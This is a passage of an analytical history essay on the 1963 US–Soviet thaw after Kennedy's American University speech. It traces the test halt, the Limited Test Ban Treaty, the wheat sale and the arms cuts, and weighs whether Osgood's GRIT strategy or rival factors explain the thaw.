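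The halt met several of Osgood's rules. Kennedy announced it as part of a general policy, it took effect at once, the Soviets could verify it, and he asked for no new concession in return. But the condition he attached applied to all "other states", including France, which had its own bomb programme and did not intend to accept a ban. A French test in the atmosphere could therefore have released the United States from its promise even if the Soviets kept theirs.

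The idea of halting atmospheric tests was at least nine months old. In September 1962 and again that December, William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency, had recommended a halt to limit fallout. Carl Kaysen, a White House official, thought a halt confined to 1963 might be feasible, and according to Goodby, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies endorsed it with conditions. The White House set the plan aside when Khrushchev's letter of 19 December seemed to offer a way to a full treaty.

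By June 1963, halting atmospheric tests required little sacrifice from the United States, whose last series had ended the previous November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, written that summer, Kennedy made the pledge partly because officials expected the Soviets to begin another atmospheric series soon, while the United States would not be ready until the summer of 1964. For about a year, then, he was giving up tests that the United States could not have carried out, and he could hope to discourage Soviet tests in the meantime. The Soviet halt of March 1958 had involved much the same trade-off. But Kennedy's pledge had no end date, so it would have required a greater sacrifice once the United States was ready to test.

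It also carried some political risk. Few people in the American government knew of either announcement in advance. Craig Hosmer, a Republican spokesman on test-ban policy, complained of a "soft policy" and said going "hat in hand to Moscow" would be fruitless, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963).

### Soviet answers in June

The Soviet government's newspaper *Izvestia* printed the whole speech on 12 June, including the attacks on communism. *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry*, a news report from that day, put the paper's circulation at more than 4.5 million. A government that controlled the press had let its citizens read an American president's case in his own words, though this had no military value. The reception was worse in France, where most papers dismissed the speech as an attempt by Kennedy and Khrushchev to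 "slam the door of the nuclear club", as Edward Murrow told Kennedy in his *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*.

The Soviets also stopped jamming the Russian broadcasts of Voice of America, the US government's foreign radio service. Bunn presents this as a response to Kennedy's speech, so that Soviet citizens could hear it. Clemens and Griffiths date the change to "May and June", so the Soviets may have begun it before Kennedy spoke. The easing was selective. In October 1963, Thompson reported that the Soviet ambassador was still denouncing Radio Liberty, an American-backed station that broadcast to the Soviet Union (Wilson Center, *Soviet Ambassador Dorynin on Radio Liberty*).

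Etzioni's later account of the episode adds an exchange at the United Nations. On 11 June the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, then in a civil war. The United States then stopped opposing full status for the Hungarian delegation, which it had contested since Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The two concessions concerned unrelated issues, as Osgood's rules allowed. Both were minor, and neither government had to trust the other to make them.

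Khrushchev praised Kennedy's speech in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, on 15 June. According to Etzioni, he also announced that he had ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. This was nominally the largest Soviet step of the month, since it concerned weapons. It is unclear what he gave up, because both countries were coming to rely more on missiles than on bombers, and no American inspector could visit a Soviet aircraft factory. An American official could reasonably have taken the announcement as a friendly signal without changing his estimate of Soviet strength.

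The Soviets answered the test halt by pausing their own atmospheric tests, Bunn writes, but they made no formal announcement. Their silence was awkward because within weeks American sensors picked up signals that might have come from a Soviet atmospheric test. A State Department list of documents from that June mentions a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site. Thompson wanted a public statement from the White House and a message to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Macmillan advised saying nothing, and Kennedy agreed. Osgood's rules offered little help with a signal that might not have been a test. Kennedy gave the Soviets the benefit of the doubt, and Goodby thinks the incident could otherwise have derailed the Moscow talks.

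On 20 June the two governments signed the agreement on the direct line, soon known as the hot line. It was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis, when, as Kennedy had said at American University, delays and misreadings could be dangerous. The Soviet Union had agreed to the line before that speech. On 5 April its delegate in Geneva accepted the American proposal "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament". The line limited neither side's weapons and gave both a safer way to manage a confrontation, so it was useful even to governments that distrusted each other completely.

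### The negotiation in Moscow

Few American officials expected much from the Moscow talks. On 13 June a group of them met to decide what the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, should discuss there. They considered a comprehensive test ban, a partial ban, a non-aggression pact and an agreement not to spread nuclear weapons, and spent most of their time on the last. Harriman said they should either stay at home, if they expected a refusal, or treat the trip as propaganda. Others doubted that a partial ban would do anything to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, its main purpose.

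Thompson, who had already discussed the partial ban with Dobrynin, raised it at that meeting. He and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had told the ambassador that the United States was ahead in tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that the Soviets could catch up under a treaty that banned only atmospheric tests. The State Department memorandum also records a possible private assurance that the Americans would limit their underground tests unless they thought the Soviets were doing too many. One set of notes records that Thompson had already given this assurance, and another only that he could give it. If he did give it, the Americans had offered the Soviets a second restraint, unknown to the public.

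Khrushchev mentioned a partial test ban to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, in mid-June. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, he blamed the West for preventing a full ban and publicly offered to prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1962 the Soviets had wanted a moratorium on underground tests to accompany such a treaty, but Khrushchev now left that out. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, although it was unclear whether he would insist on it.

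On 10 July, Kennedy instructed Harriman to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get and to fall back on a partial one. At the first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections, withdrawing his December offer of two or three. Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, restated their governments' preference for a full ban and turned to the partial one. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Khrushchev also proposed freezing military budgets at their 1963 levels and agreeing on the size of the forces in East and West Germany. Harriman left the meeting convinced that Khrushchev would sign without a non-aggression pact.

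The Western governments already had a draft treaty, which they had presented in Geneva in August 1962 and the Soviets had rejected at once. Most of the work in Moscow concerned two of its clauses, both of which the Soviets disliked. One would have let a party carry out peaceful nuclear explosions in the three banned environments if the others agreed. The other let a country withdraw if another state's test threatened its security. On 17 July the Americans gave up the first in exchange for the second, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of its published arms control documents. The negotiators softened the withdrawal clause by describing its grounds less directly. They also agreed that all three governments would hold the signed copies.

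Gromyko pressed for the non-aggression pact for several more days and then accepted a promise that the governments would discuss it with their allies. Harriman stopped pressing on the spread of nuclear weapons when he found that neither Gromyko nor Khrushchev was interested. France remained a problem for both sides. Kennedy secretly offered President Charles de Gaulle technical help with the French bomb if France gave up atmospheric tests, and de Gaulle refused. Goodby thinks the refusal was fortunate, since the Soviets might otherwise have concluded that France was testing on America's behalf.

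The three delegations initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, ten days after talks began. The next day Khrushchev told Harriman that the American University speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

### The treaty and its price at home

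The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground explosions as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Any state may join. The treaty has no expiry date, but a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, because it permits the underground tests that had caused the inspection dispute.

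Unlike the June gestures, the treaty required a lasting military sacrifice from both sides. Neither could again test its largest bombs in the open or measure what a nuclear explosion in the air would do to its own missiles and radars. But both could still test new warhead designs underground and build as many warheads as they liked.

Kennedy still had to win over the Senate and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In July the Chiefs had each said that a partial ban was not in the national interest. Rusk and Harriman assured them that the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war or rule out peaceful underground explosions. Kennedy added several senators to the delegation that went to Moscow for the signing, partly to interest them in the treaty. The Chiefs agreed to support the treaty if the government adopted safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate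 approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October.

The safeguards made the treaty acceptable to its American critics but less impressive as a conciliatory step. In August the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests. According to the August memorandum, if Thompson had indeed promised restraint in underground testing, the Soviets must regard the safeguards as "a low blow". A government that makes concessions abroad often has to compensate its own military, and its rival sees both the concessions and the compensation.

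The United States resumed underground testing almost as soon as the treaty was signed, and the Soviet government chose to overlook the tests. Soviet radio did broadcast a statement on 4 September by J. D. Bernal, the British president of the pro-Soviet World Peace Council, who called them "an affront to humanity". Clemens and Griffiths understand that the authorities then told Soviet news agencies not to carry the statement again. They found no further Soviet criticism of the tests until a broadcast to Italy on 12 October. For more than a month the Soviet government gave up an easy propaganda victory, and it could not claim credit for this restraint because hardly anyone outside the government would have known about it.

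### Space, the moon and wheat

The next exchange, over weapons in space, was quicker. An American official, Roswell Gilpatric, had said in September 1962 that the United States meant to keep the arms race out of space. In June 1963 the Soviet delegate in Geneva rejected a Mexican draft treaty on the subject. On 19 September Gromyko reversed that position at the UN General Assembly and offered an agreement not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The following day Kennedy agreed to talks, and on 3 October the foreign ministers agreed in principle. Two weeks later the General Assembly called on all states to keep such weapons out of orbit.

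Soviet accounts of the agreement became less definite within a week. On 10 October Soviet radio reported an "agreement in principle" among three powers, but by 17 October it was describing an American and Soviet "expression" of "intention". Clemens and Griffiths think the Soviets may have exaggerated at first, or the Americans may have drawn back. Soviet commentators did not complain, and praised the resolution as a further relaxation of tension. Neither country had nuclear weapons in orbit, which made the pledge easy to make and worth making early. The two governments made it binding in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

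Kennedy also used his UN speech of 20 September to suggest that the Americans and Soviets go to the moon together. The proposal was surprising because he had made a moon landing a national goal in 1961, and a joint expedition would have replaced an American victory with a shared one. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. By Osgood's standards it was a poor initiative, because it needed years of close technical cooperation before it could produce anything.

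On 9 October Kennedy announced that he would allow American companies to sell surplus wheat to the Soviet Union, which had suffered a bad harvest. He expected sales of about $250 million, paid in dollars or gold on ordinary commercial terms, and insisted that the decision did not mean a new trade policy. Some Americans objected to feeding an enemy. The sale is weak evidence of American goodwill, because farmers and shippers stood to gain and it would help the balance of payments. But it did give part of the American public a stake in better relations, which test halts and space resolutions did not.

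### A slower autumn

The exchange slowed just as the treaty came into force. Western governments opened talks on 11 October about the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several nations. American officials intended the fleet to satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb of its own, but the Soviets feared that it would help West Germany get one. On 21 October the Soviet news agency TASS issued the first major warning to the West since the treaty was signed, saying that the fleet could obstruct further agreements. Four days later Khrushchev warned against letting the thaw lead to the "moral and spiritual demobilization" of those who campaigned for disarmament.

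The Americans had also failed to take up several Soviet proposals. In July Khrushchev had suggested the non-aggression pact, a freeze or cut in military budgets, fewer foreign troops in Germany and measures against surprise attack. When his negotiators raised the pact in Geneva in August, the American delegate told them bluntly that it did not belong there. As Moscow saw it, the Soviets had answered Kennedy's speech, dropped two of their conditions for a treaty and kept quiet about American tests, while their own proposals for next steps had produced nothing. An American could have replied that several of these proposals would have divided NATO, which was probably part of their appeal to Khrushchev.

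On 22 November, the day Kennedy was assassinated, a UN committee approved legal principles for the use of space. The Soviets had made this possible by giving up several demands, including a ban on private activity in space. Clemens and Griffiths list Kennedy's death and Khrushchev's failure to control his dispute with China among the reasons that further agreements became unlikely for some time.

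### Cuts by mutual example

The exchange resumed in December, this time in military spending. On 13 December Khrushchev announced a cut in the Soviet military budget of about 4 per cent of published spending and said he might reduce the armed forces. He had no agreement with the Americans and set no conditions. By the end of the year he was speaking of disarmament by "mutual example", or, in the version Bunn quotes, "a policy of reciprocal example in the matter of reducing the armaments race". Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, also reduced American military spending. Bunn's earlier article for the Belfer Center, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), points out that Etzioni's study of 1963 missed the steps that continued under Johnson.

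The budget cuts were hard to verify. The published Soviet figure left out much military spending, so a reduction in it might have reflected a change in accounting. Soviet media presented the cut as a contribution to peace shortly before NATO ministers met in Paris on 16 December to discuss the Multilateral Force. Clemens and Griffiths judge that the Soviets hoped to influence that meeting.

The most substantial cuts were in the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. In January 1964 Johnson announced a first reduction in American production and said that the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs. After private talks, the American, British and Soviet governments announced cuts simultaneously on 20 April. Johnson said that the American reductions together would lower plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production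 by 40 per cent over four years. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to reduce uranium enrichment substantially over several years. Britain was already ending its military production of plutonium.

These cuts slowed the growth of the stockpiles without reducing them. The United States had more fissile material than it expected to need, so Johnson gave up production capacity that had become expensive and unnecessary. The Soviets started from a smaller stockpile, so stopping two reactors may have been a bigger sacrifice for them, though nobody outside the Soviet Union could check whether they had done it. Each government could reverse its decision without breaking a treaty.

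Bunn writes that the two sides consulted informally before each cut in these months, including small troop withdrawals from Central Europe, but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Consultation removed much of the risk that Osgood had expected the side moving first to take. It also avoided the disputes over inspection and ratification that a treaty would have brought. However, the cuts were vague, and each side could choose the ones that suited it.

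Formal negotiations stalled over the same winter. When the Geneva conference reopened on 21 January, the Americans proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers and a reduction in bomber forces. The Soviets rejected both and called for the destruction of all bombers. By March Gromyko was publicly blaming the West for the deadlock, seven weeks before his government joined in the fissile-material cuts. Those cuts, announced in April, were the last arms control agreement, formal or informal, before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964.

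## Whether the unilateral steps caused the 1963 thaw

Kennedy spoke at American University on 10 June 1963, and eight weeks later the foreign ministers signed a treaty. The speech certainly impressed Khrushchev, and the Wilson Center's *President Kennedy's Momentous Two Days* concludes that it led to the treaty. But Khrushchev had agreed to receive the test-ban emissaries a month before the speech, and he had other reasons to want an agreement.

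### Etzioni's argument

The best-known case for the unilateral steps is *The Kennedy Experiment* (Etzioni, 1970), an article first published in 1967. Etzioni had recommended such steps in his 1962 proposal for gradualism, and he treated the months between the speech and Kennedy's death as a trial of that proposal. He had predicted that a rival would answer symbolic gestures and that serious negotiations could follow. Because he published this before the events, he could not have invented the theory to fit them.

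He counted the public steps on both sides from Kennedy's speech to the wheat sale. The hot line, the test-ban treaty and the agreement on space were joint measures. On this reading, the Soviets answered most of the early American gestures, and negotiated measures followed the symbolic ones.

He also pointed to a friendlier tone in the press and to polls in which American support for the treaty grew over the summer. This shows that the mood changed but does little to explain why. Kennedy spent the summer campaigning for the treaty, so American opinion might have moved even if the speech had made no impression in Moscow. The first public reaction to the speech was slight. According to the encyclopaedia entry *American University speech*, the White House received 896 letters about it in the first week, against more than 28,000 about a bill on freight charges. Soviet newspapers printed what the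 government wanted, so the friendlier tone in *Izvestia* was another diplomatic step and is little evidence of what Soviet citizens or officials thought.

Etzioni believed the process stopped because it was working too well. In passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he wrote that the administration thought the mood in the West "was getting out of hand" and wanted no further accommodation as an election year approached. The Soviets had also begun to offer initiatives. Washington had to answer them or spoil the new spirit, "but it could lose control of the experiment".

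The events of that autumn support the part about Soviet initiatives, since the Americans turned down the non-aggression pact and opened talks on the Multilateral Force. The part about the election fits less well. The exchange slowed in October 1963 but continued under Johnson, who cut military spending and fissile-material production in the year he was running for president. The Belfer Center article notes that Etzioni's study left out Johnson's steps.

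His choice of a starting date is a bigger problem. The United States moved first if the account begins on 10 June, but Kennedy was responding if it begins on 5 April, when the Soviets accepted the hot line, or in December 1962, when Khrushchev offered two or three inspections. Horowitz had already credited both sides in 1965. He thought unilateral pressure had helped to produce the hot line and the test ban, but noted that the Americans had urged the first and the Soviets the second.

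### What each explanation predicts

If the unilateral steps caused the thaw, Soviet steps should have come soon after American ones and grown larger as the exchange went on, though they did not have to concern the same subjects. The rival explanations imply different timing and different kinds of steps.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected steps | Where it fits badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
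| Unilateral steps | Days or weeks after 10 June | Varied and growing | Khrushchev accepted the hot line and the emissaries earlier |
| Fear after Cuba | From November 1962 | Crisis communication, fewer confrontations | Test-ban talks failed in January 1963 |
| Sino-Soviet split | Once reconciliation with China had failed | An agreement China would reject | Khrushchev showed little interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons |
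| Soviet economic need | After the bad harvest of 1963 | Trade, cuts in military spending | The June steps and the treaty came first |
| German nuclear question | When West Germany seemed closer to nuclear weapons | Limits on forces and weapons in Germany | Khrushchev signed without obtaining any |
| Bargain already under way | Before 10 June | Steps on subjects in the private letters | The letters don't account for Yemen or the jamming |

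### Cuba

Both leaders came out of the missile crisis frightened. Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, writes that they realised they had avoided war as much by luck as by statesmanship. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, connect the fear to an approaching nuclear stalemate, which made both powers more willing to accept the status quo. Wenger and Suri find that neither side was seriously willing to risk nuclear war after October 1962.

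The hot line is almost exactly what we would expect if fear from the Cuban missile crisis caused the thaw. Khrushchev also wrote in December 1962 that the end of the crisis had opened the way to a test ban. But the fear must have been at its height that autumn, and the test-ban talks still broke down in January. Fear also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles, so that they would not have to back down again. The crisis can explain why both leaders wanted an agreement, but not why they reached one in July or why it concerned nuclear tests.

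It may, however, explain why gestures worked in 1963 when they had failed before. Early in 1961, Kennedy asked the Soviets for six months without new crises, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*, and they released the crew of the RB-47. Within weeks they were challenging him in Laos and then Berlin.

The Cuban missile crisis could have made the thaw possible by changing the payoffs in the earlier tables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a side that arms while its rival holds back gets 4. Khrushchev had tried for an advantage of that kind by putting missiles in Cuba. If the crisis led him to value such an advantage at only 2, the game became an assurance game, and a first conciliatory step that would have been useless in 1961 became useful. The thaw would then have needed both the crisis, to change what the leaders wanted, and the steps of June, to change what they expected of each other.

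### China

By 1960 the Soviet Union's quarrel with China was serious, and Moscow had cut off nuclear assistance and withdrawn nearly all its specialists. American officials were slow to believe in the quarrel. At Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev defended China at such length that Kennedy came away thinking the two countries were on very good terms. *The Monolith Cracking* (Wang, 2020), a study based on the Kennedy administration's documents, finds that American officials agreed on how deep the quarrel went only after late 1962.

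By 1962, however, American intelligence analysts saw no better than an even chance that the Soviet Union and China would avoid a definitive split that year, and they expected the Soviets to move towards the West as a result. They were predicting a thaw that didn't depend on any American gesture, and it came a year later.

The dates in July 1963 also fit. Soviet and Chinese party delegations began talks in Moscow on 5 July. On 14 July the Soviet leadership published an open letter attacking the Chinese, and Harriman's negotiations opened the next day. Time's *Cold War* reported that after the treaty China accused Moscow of "a dirty fraud" and of selling out Communists everywhere. *Pravda* replied that "the madmen will have to shut up".

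Yet the quarrel with China could also have pushed Khrushchev toward a harder line. American officials also warned in 1962 that he might have to "display militancy" against the West to show other Communists that his policies worked. Since the split could explain either a harsher or a friendlier Soviet line, it can't be used to predict which one he would take. It better explains the timing. Khrushchev had something to lose by dealing with the Americans while a reconciliation with China was still possible, and by mid-July 1963 he had much less to lose.

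Historians disagree about American motives too. Several, including Gordon Chang and Lorenz Lüthi, hold that the Kennedy administration came to use the test ban to drive China and the Soviet Union further apart. Wang argues that the administration pursued the treaty because it feared the Chinese bomb. He says it wanted to exploit the split without making it worse, because it hoped the Soviets would restrain China, which they could do only if they kept some influence there. Former officials interviewed by the scholar Wan-chin Tai also denied that they had meant to divide the two countries, although officials' accounts of their own intentions are not the most reliable evidence.

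Khrushchev doesn't seem to have shared the American worry about a Chinese bomb. He told Harriman that it would be "a long time" before China had its own bombs. China tested one in October 1964. If China influenced his decision to sign, it was more likely because an agreement with Kennedy showed other Communist parties that his policy of coexistence could produce results.

### Wheat and Germany

A poor country trying to keep up in an arms race with a rich one has an interest in slowing the race. If that was Khrushchev's motive, he would have wanted trade and lower military spending, and by the end of 1963 he had bought American wheat and announced a budget cut. *Two Views of the World Scene*, a review in the magazine Dissent, reports that the diplomat and historian George Kennan criticized the wheat sale, saying it would allow the Russians to go on giving their farmers too little incentive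 to grow grain.

Economic need explains the later steps far better than the early ones. Khrushchev had printed Kennedy's speech, eased the jamming and signed the treaty before the full extent of the bad harvest was known, and moving tests underground doesn't save much money. The explanation also applies to the Americans, who wanted to sell surplus grain and had more fissile material than they expected to use.

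Soviet leaders also feared a West German army with nuclear weapons. Wenger and Suri trace Khrushchev's threatening behaviour in the Berlin and Cuban crises to this fear and to fear of an American first strike. In 1963 he proposed both a non-aggression pact and an agreement on the size of the forces in Germany, as one would expect if fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany also drove his diplomacy that year. The Soviet warnings of October, after NATO governments opened talks on the Multilateral Force, are also consistent with this explanation.

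But when Khrushchev signed the treaty, he had obtained only a promise to discuss a non-aggression pact. West Germany joined the treaty in August and so gave up atmospheric tests, but it could still have received weapons from an ally. Time reported that the West German government feared the treaty, combined with a non-aggression agreement, would raise East Germany's standing and weaken hopes of reunification. So Khrushchev may have made a small diplomatic gain over Germany, but it did little to limit nuclear weapons there.

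### The bargain before the speech

The private diplomacy of the spring is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, because much of it is documented and dated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Kennedy asked his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, in late May to write the American University address, partly to revive the test-ban talks. Khrushchev had already accepted the emissaries by then, so the speech was in part a move within a negotiation both leaders had agreed to hold. The White House kept the speech's contents from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case they tried to stop it.

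Other people were also urging conciliation. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, met Khrushchev in April and came home urging Kennedy to make a dramatic peace offer. On 27 May, two weeks before Kennedy spoke, 34 senators sponsored a resolution supporting a partial treaty to ban tests in the atmosphere and under water.

Still, Khrushchev had agreed only to talk. He had been rejecting any treaty that left out underground tests, and he is not known to have raised a partial ban until mid-June, a few days after the speech. But Thompson had discussed a partial ban privately with the Soviet ambassador by 13 June, so Khrushchev could have been responding to Thompson as much as to Kennedy's speech.

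The dates make it unlikely that the speech started the thaw. The speech is the most plausible cause of the small Soviet gestures in mid-June, and it probably made a partial treaty easier for Khrushchev to defend to colleagues who distrusted the Americans. He might well have signed such a treaty without the speech, given how far the private bargaining had gone and how bad his relations with China were.

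### Whether Kennedy had read Osgood

The events of 1963 were a deliberate trial of GRIT if Kennedy was following Osgood's book, and only happened to resemble one if he wasn't. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center article that Kennedy "was familiar with" the book, but cites no document. He may have heard this from someone who was there, since his father, George Bunn, was the arms control agency's general counsel at the time, but it would still be a recollection passed on fifty years later.

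McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave a very different account. According to a 1987 report in Clinton St. Quarterly, he said that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the American University speech. This report is also second-hand and late, and Kennedy could have read a book without telling Bundy. Bundy's claim that Kennedy planned no further initiatives is harder to dismiss, because GRIT calls for a series of steps, and a president who meant to carry out such a series would have needed his national security adviser's help.

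The surviving papers from the time attribute the test halt to concern about fallout and to the testing schedule, neither of which is related to Osgood's psychological theory.

Kennedy's talk of a "vicious and dangerous cycle" sounds like Osgood, but the idea of a conflict spiral was common by 1963, and he could have found it in many places. Osgood and Etzioni had both published by then, and Republicans had made *The liberal papers* notorious the year before, so people around the president may have absorbed some of the argument without knowing the name. There is little evidence of more direct influence.

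### The sequence against Osgood's rules

A government can test a strategy it hasn't read about if it does roughly what the strategy requires. The Americans followed some of Osgood's rules in 1963 but not others.

| Osgood's rule | American conduct in 1963 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announce each step as part of a policy | Kennedy did so on 10 June, but denied that the wheat sale meant a new trade policy | Partly followed |
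| Invite an answer without demanding one | The test halt depended on other states' restraint | Partly followed |
| Carry out the step on schedule | The test halt took effect at once | Followed |
| Choose steps the rival can verify | Soviet instruments could detect an atmospheric test | Followed for the main step |
| Vary the steps | They concerned arms, space, trade and the United Nations | Followed |
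| Keep the next step unpredictable | The speech surprised much of Kennedy's own government | Followed |
| Keep a deterrent | The United States gave up no weapons | Followed |
| Act sincerely | Goodwill and the testing schedule pointed the same way | Unclear |
| Enlarge the steps as the rival answers | Later unilateral steps were no riskier than the first | Not followed |
| Continue for a considerable time | The Americans slowed down after four months | Not followed |

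Most of the rules Kennedy followed required little sacrifice, and he neglected the one that gives the strategy its name, which is that a government should take larger risks once its rival has reciprocated. By early July the Soviets had paused their tests and offered a partial test ban treaty. Kennedy's next notable unilateral steps were a proposal for a joint moon mission, which needed Soviet participation, and a commercial sale of grain. The largest American sacrifice of the year was the treaty, which the governments negotiated in Moscow. In this respect 1963 resembles Etzioni's gradualism, in which negotiation has a definite place, more than GRIT.

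Kennedy kept to his pledge in the summer despite the suspected Soviet test, as Osgood would have wanted. But in the autumn the Soviet Union made proposals faster than Washington cared to answer them. Osgood had planned carefully for a rival that didn't respond, but he had planned much less carefully for the possibility that the government using his strategy would lose interest once its rival responded.

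These departures limit what anyone can conclude about GRIT from the thaw. Osgood could claim the improvement in relations as some support for announced, varied and verifiable first steps, but if relations had stayed cold, he could have blamed the missing escalation. Neither side tried the long progression from small steps to large ones, which was the part of the strategy that was supposed to end an arms race.

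### How deep the thaw went

Some critics thought there was not much of a thaw to explain. Clinton St. Quarterly printed the view that the powers could sign the test ban treaty only because there was "a hole in it" that allowed underground testing, and that its ultimate effect was to legitimize testing. During the cold war the United States carried out about 800 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 500, most of them after 1963.

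Both countries also continued to build missiles. The American force of land-based intercontinental missiles grew to 1,054 by 1967. The Soviet force grew from about a hundred in 1963 to more than 1,500 in 1972. Wenger and Suri point out that allied governments kept counting warheads and politicians still valued superiority, even though a nuclear war would have been suicidal for both sides. They write that détente after the treaty became "a thin, elite veneer of great power stability", with the violence displaced to places such as Vietnam.

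This criticism is strong against the claim that 1963 reversed the arms race, but weaker against the treaty itself. The United States and the Soviet Union did not test in the atmosphere again during the cold war, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. The two governments would have gone on testing underground even without a treaty, because they couldn't agree on inspections. But the critics have a point about the safeguards Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs, which committed him to underground testing that would otherwise have been optional.

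Defenders of the treaty reply that it mainly changed expectations. Time reported that Rusk, arriving in Moscow for the signing, said the test ban "could become a historic event", depending on "what follows". Later agreements banned nuclear weapons in orbit (1967), sought to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons (1968) and limited missiles and missile defences (1972). The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage* (2013) credits a "skein" of such agreements, some of them tacit, with averting the danger of unintended confrontations.

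The 1963 test ban could plausibly have led to later treaties. After it, no American official could correctly say that the Soviets would never sign an acceptable nuclear agreement or that the Senate would never approve one. Negotiators had also learned that they could set aside a part of the problem that needed inspectors and settle the rest. In terms of the assurance game, each side had reason to think the other more likely to hold back. The preamble to the 1968 treaty refers to the test ban.

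The new expectations also spread to West Germany. Egon Bahr was press spokesman for Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin. On 15 July 1963, the day the Moscow talks opened, Bahr gave a speech at Tutzing calling for "change through rapprochement" with the East. *55 Jahre Strategie des Friedens*, published by the German détente campaign Neue Entspannungspolitik, describes Bahr's approach as the German version of Kennedy's strategy. Brandt made the approach government policy when he became chancellor in 1969.

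The gap in time weakens the reply. Wenger and Suri date a period of stagnation from 1964 to 1968 and "high détente" from 1969, and by then much else had changed. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles, so both sides had a reason to accept limits. China had nuclear weapons, which gave both sides a reason to stop more countries from getting them. The test ban probably made the agreements of 1967 and 1968 easier to reach, but its contribution to the missile agreements of 1972 is much harder to determine.

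### One case without a comparison

No one can observe what would have happened if Kennedy had given a conventional speech and made no promise about testing. Spangler (1991) describes a related difficulty in *Force and Accommodation in World Politics*, a study of American crisis diplomacy. Governments in a crisis usually mix threats with concessions, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the outcome. This was true in 1963, because Kennedy had military superiority when he offered to stop atmospheric tests, and eight months earlier he had forced Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The treaty can therefore be credited either to the offer, which would support GRIT, or to American superiority, which would support peace through strength.

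A simple formula shows how much depends on what can't be observed. Let *p* be the chance of a thaw in 1963 with the unilateral steps and *q* the chance without them. If the steps could only have helped, then, given that a thaw occurred, the chance that it depended on them is:

(*p* − *q*) ÷ *p*

Suppose *p* was 80 per cent. If the chance of a thaw from Cuba, China and the private letters alone was 20 per cent, there is a 75 per cent chance that the thaw depended on the steps. If the chance without the steps was 60 per cent, the chance that the thaw depended on them falls to 25 per cent. Etzioni's evidence is compatible with both possibilities, because he could observe only what happened with the steps.

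Earlier episodes are partial substitutes. *Time* noted during Kennedy's presidency that relations since the war had gone through cycles of "freeze and mild thaw", so *q* was not zero. In the winter after the missile crisis, both leaders feared war but neither had yet made a public gesture like those of June 1963, and the talks failed. This is some evidence that fear alone was not enough. Early in 1961 there were friendly gestures without a recent brush with war, and they failed too. Both cases fit the idea that the thaw needed fear and gestures together. But the Soviet quarrel with China also became much worse between 1961 and the summer of 1963, which could explain the same pattern.

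More cases would help, especially rivalries in which one side took conciliatory steps that failed to reduce tension, since writers are much less likely to celebrate those. But the rivalries would also differ from one another in many ways. Psychologists tried to avoid that problem by setting up small artificial conflicts, in which they could introduce conciliatory steps for some pairs of players but not others.

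## Laboratory tests and simulations, 1963–2026

The first experiment on GRIT appeared in 1963. Most later experiments used games played for points, usually between a student and an opponent whose moves the experimenter had programmed. These games allowed controlled comparisons, but they were very unlike the conflict Osgood had in mind.

### Fictional countries and stepwise disarmament

The earliest experiment was the one that most resembled international politics. In *A Study of Strategic Doctrines Using the Inter-Nation Simulation*, Crow (1963) tested strategic doctrines, including Osgood's, in a game in which participants governed fictional countries. They divided resources between arms and their citizens' needs, and dealt with one another through messages and conferences. Later advocates of GRIT counted the study as support. But a simulation of this kind is a poor way to measure a strategy's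 effect. The players in a run react to each other for hours, so a run with a dozen people yields one result rather than twelve independent ones, and one stubborn participant can change it.

Two-person games are much quicker to repeat. But as Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues pointed out in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, the usual Prisoner's Dilemma experiment lets a player only cooperate completely or defect completely. A player can repeat a conciliatory step but can't take a larger one, so the steps can't be graduated. Anatol Rapoport and Pilisuk, in *Stepwise Disarmament and Sudden Destruction in a Two-Person Game*, offered an alternative in which players disarm by degrees, converting missiles into factories. A player who converts many missiles gains from the factories but is exposed to a rival who has kept its missiles.

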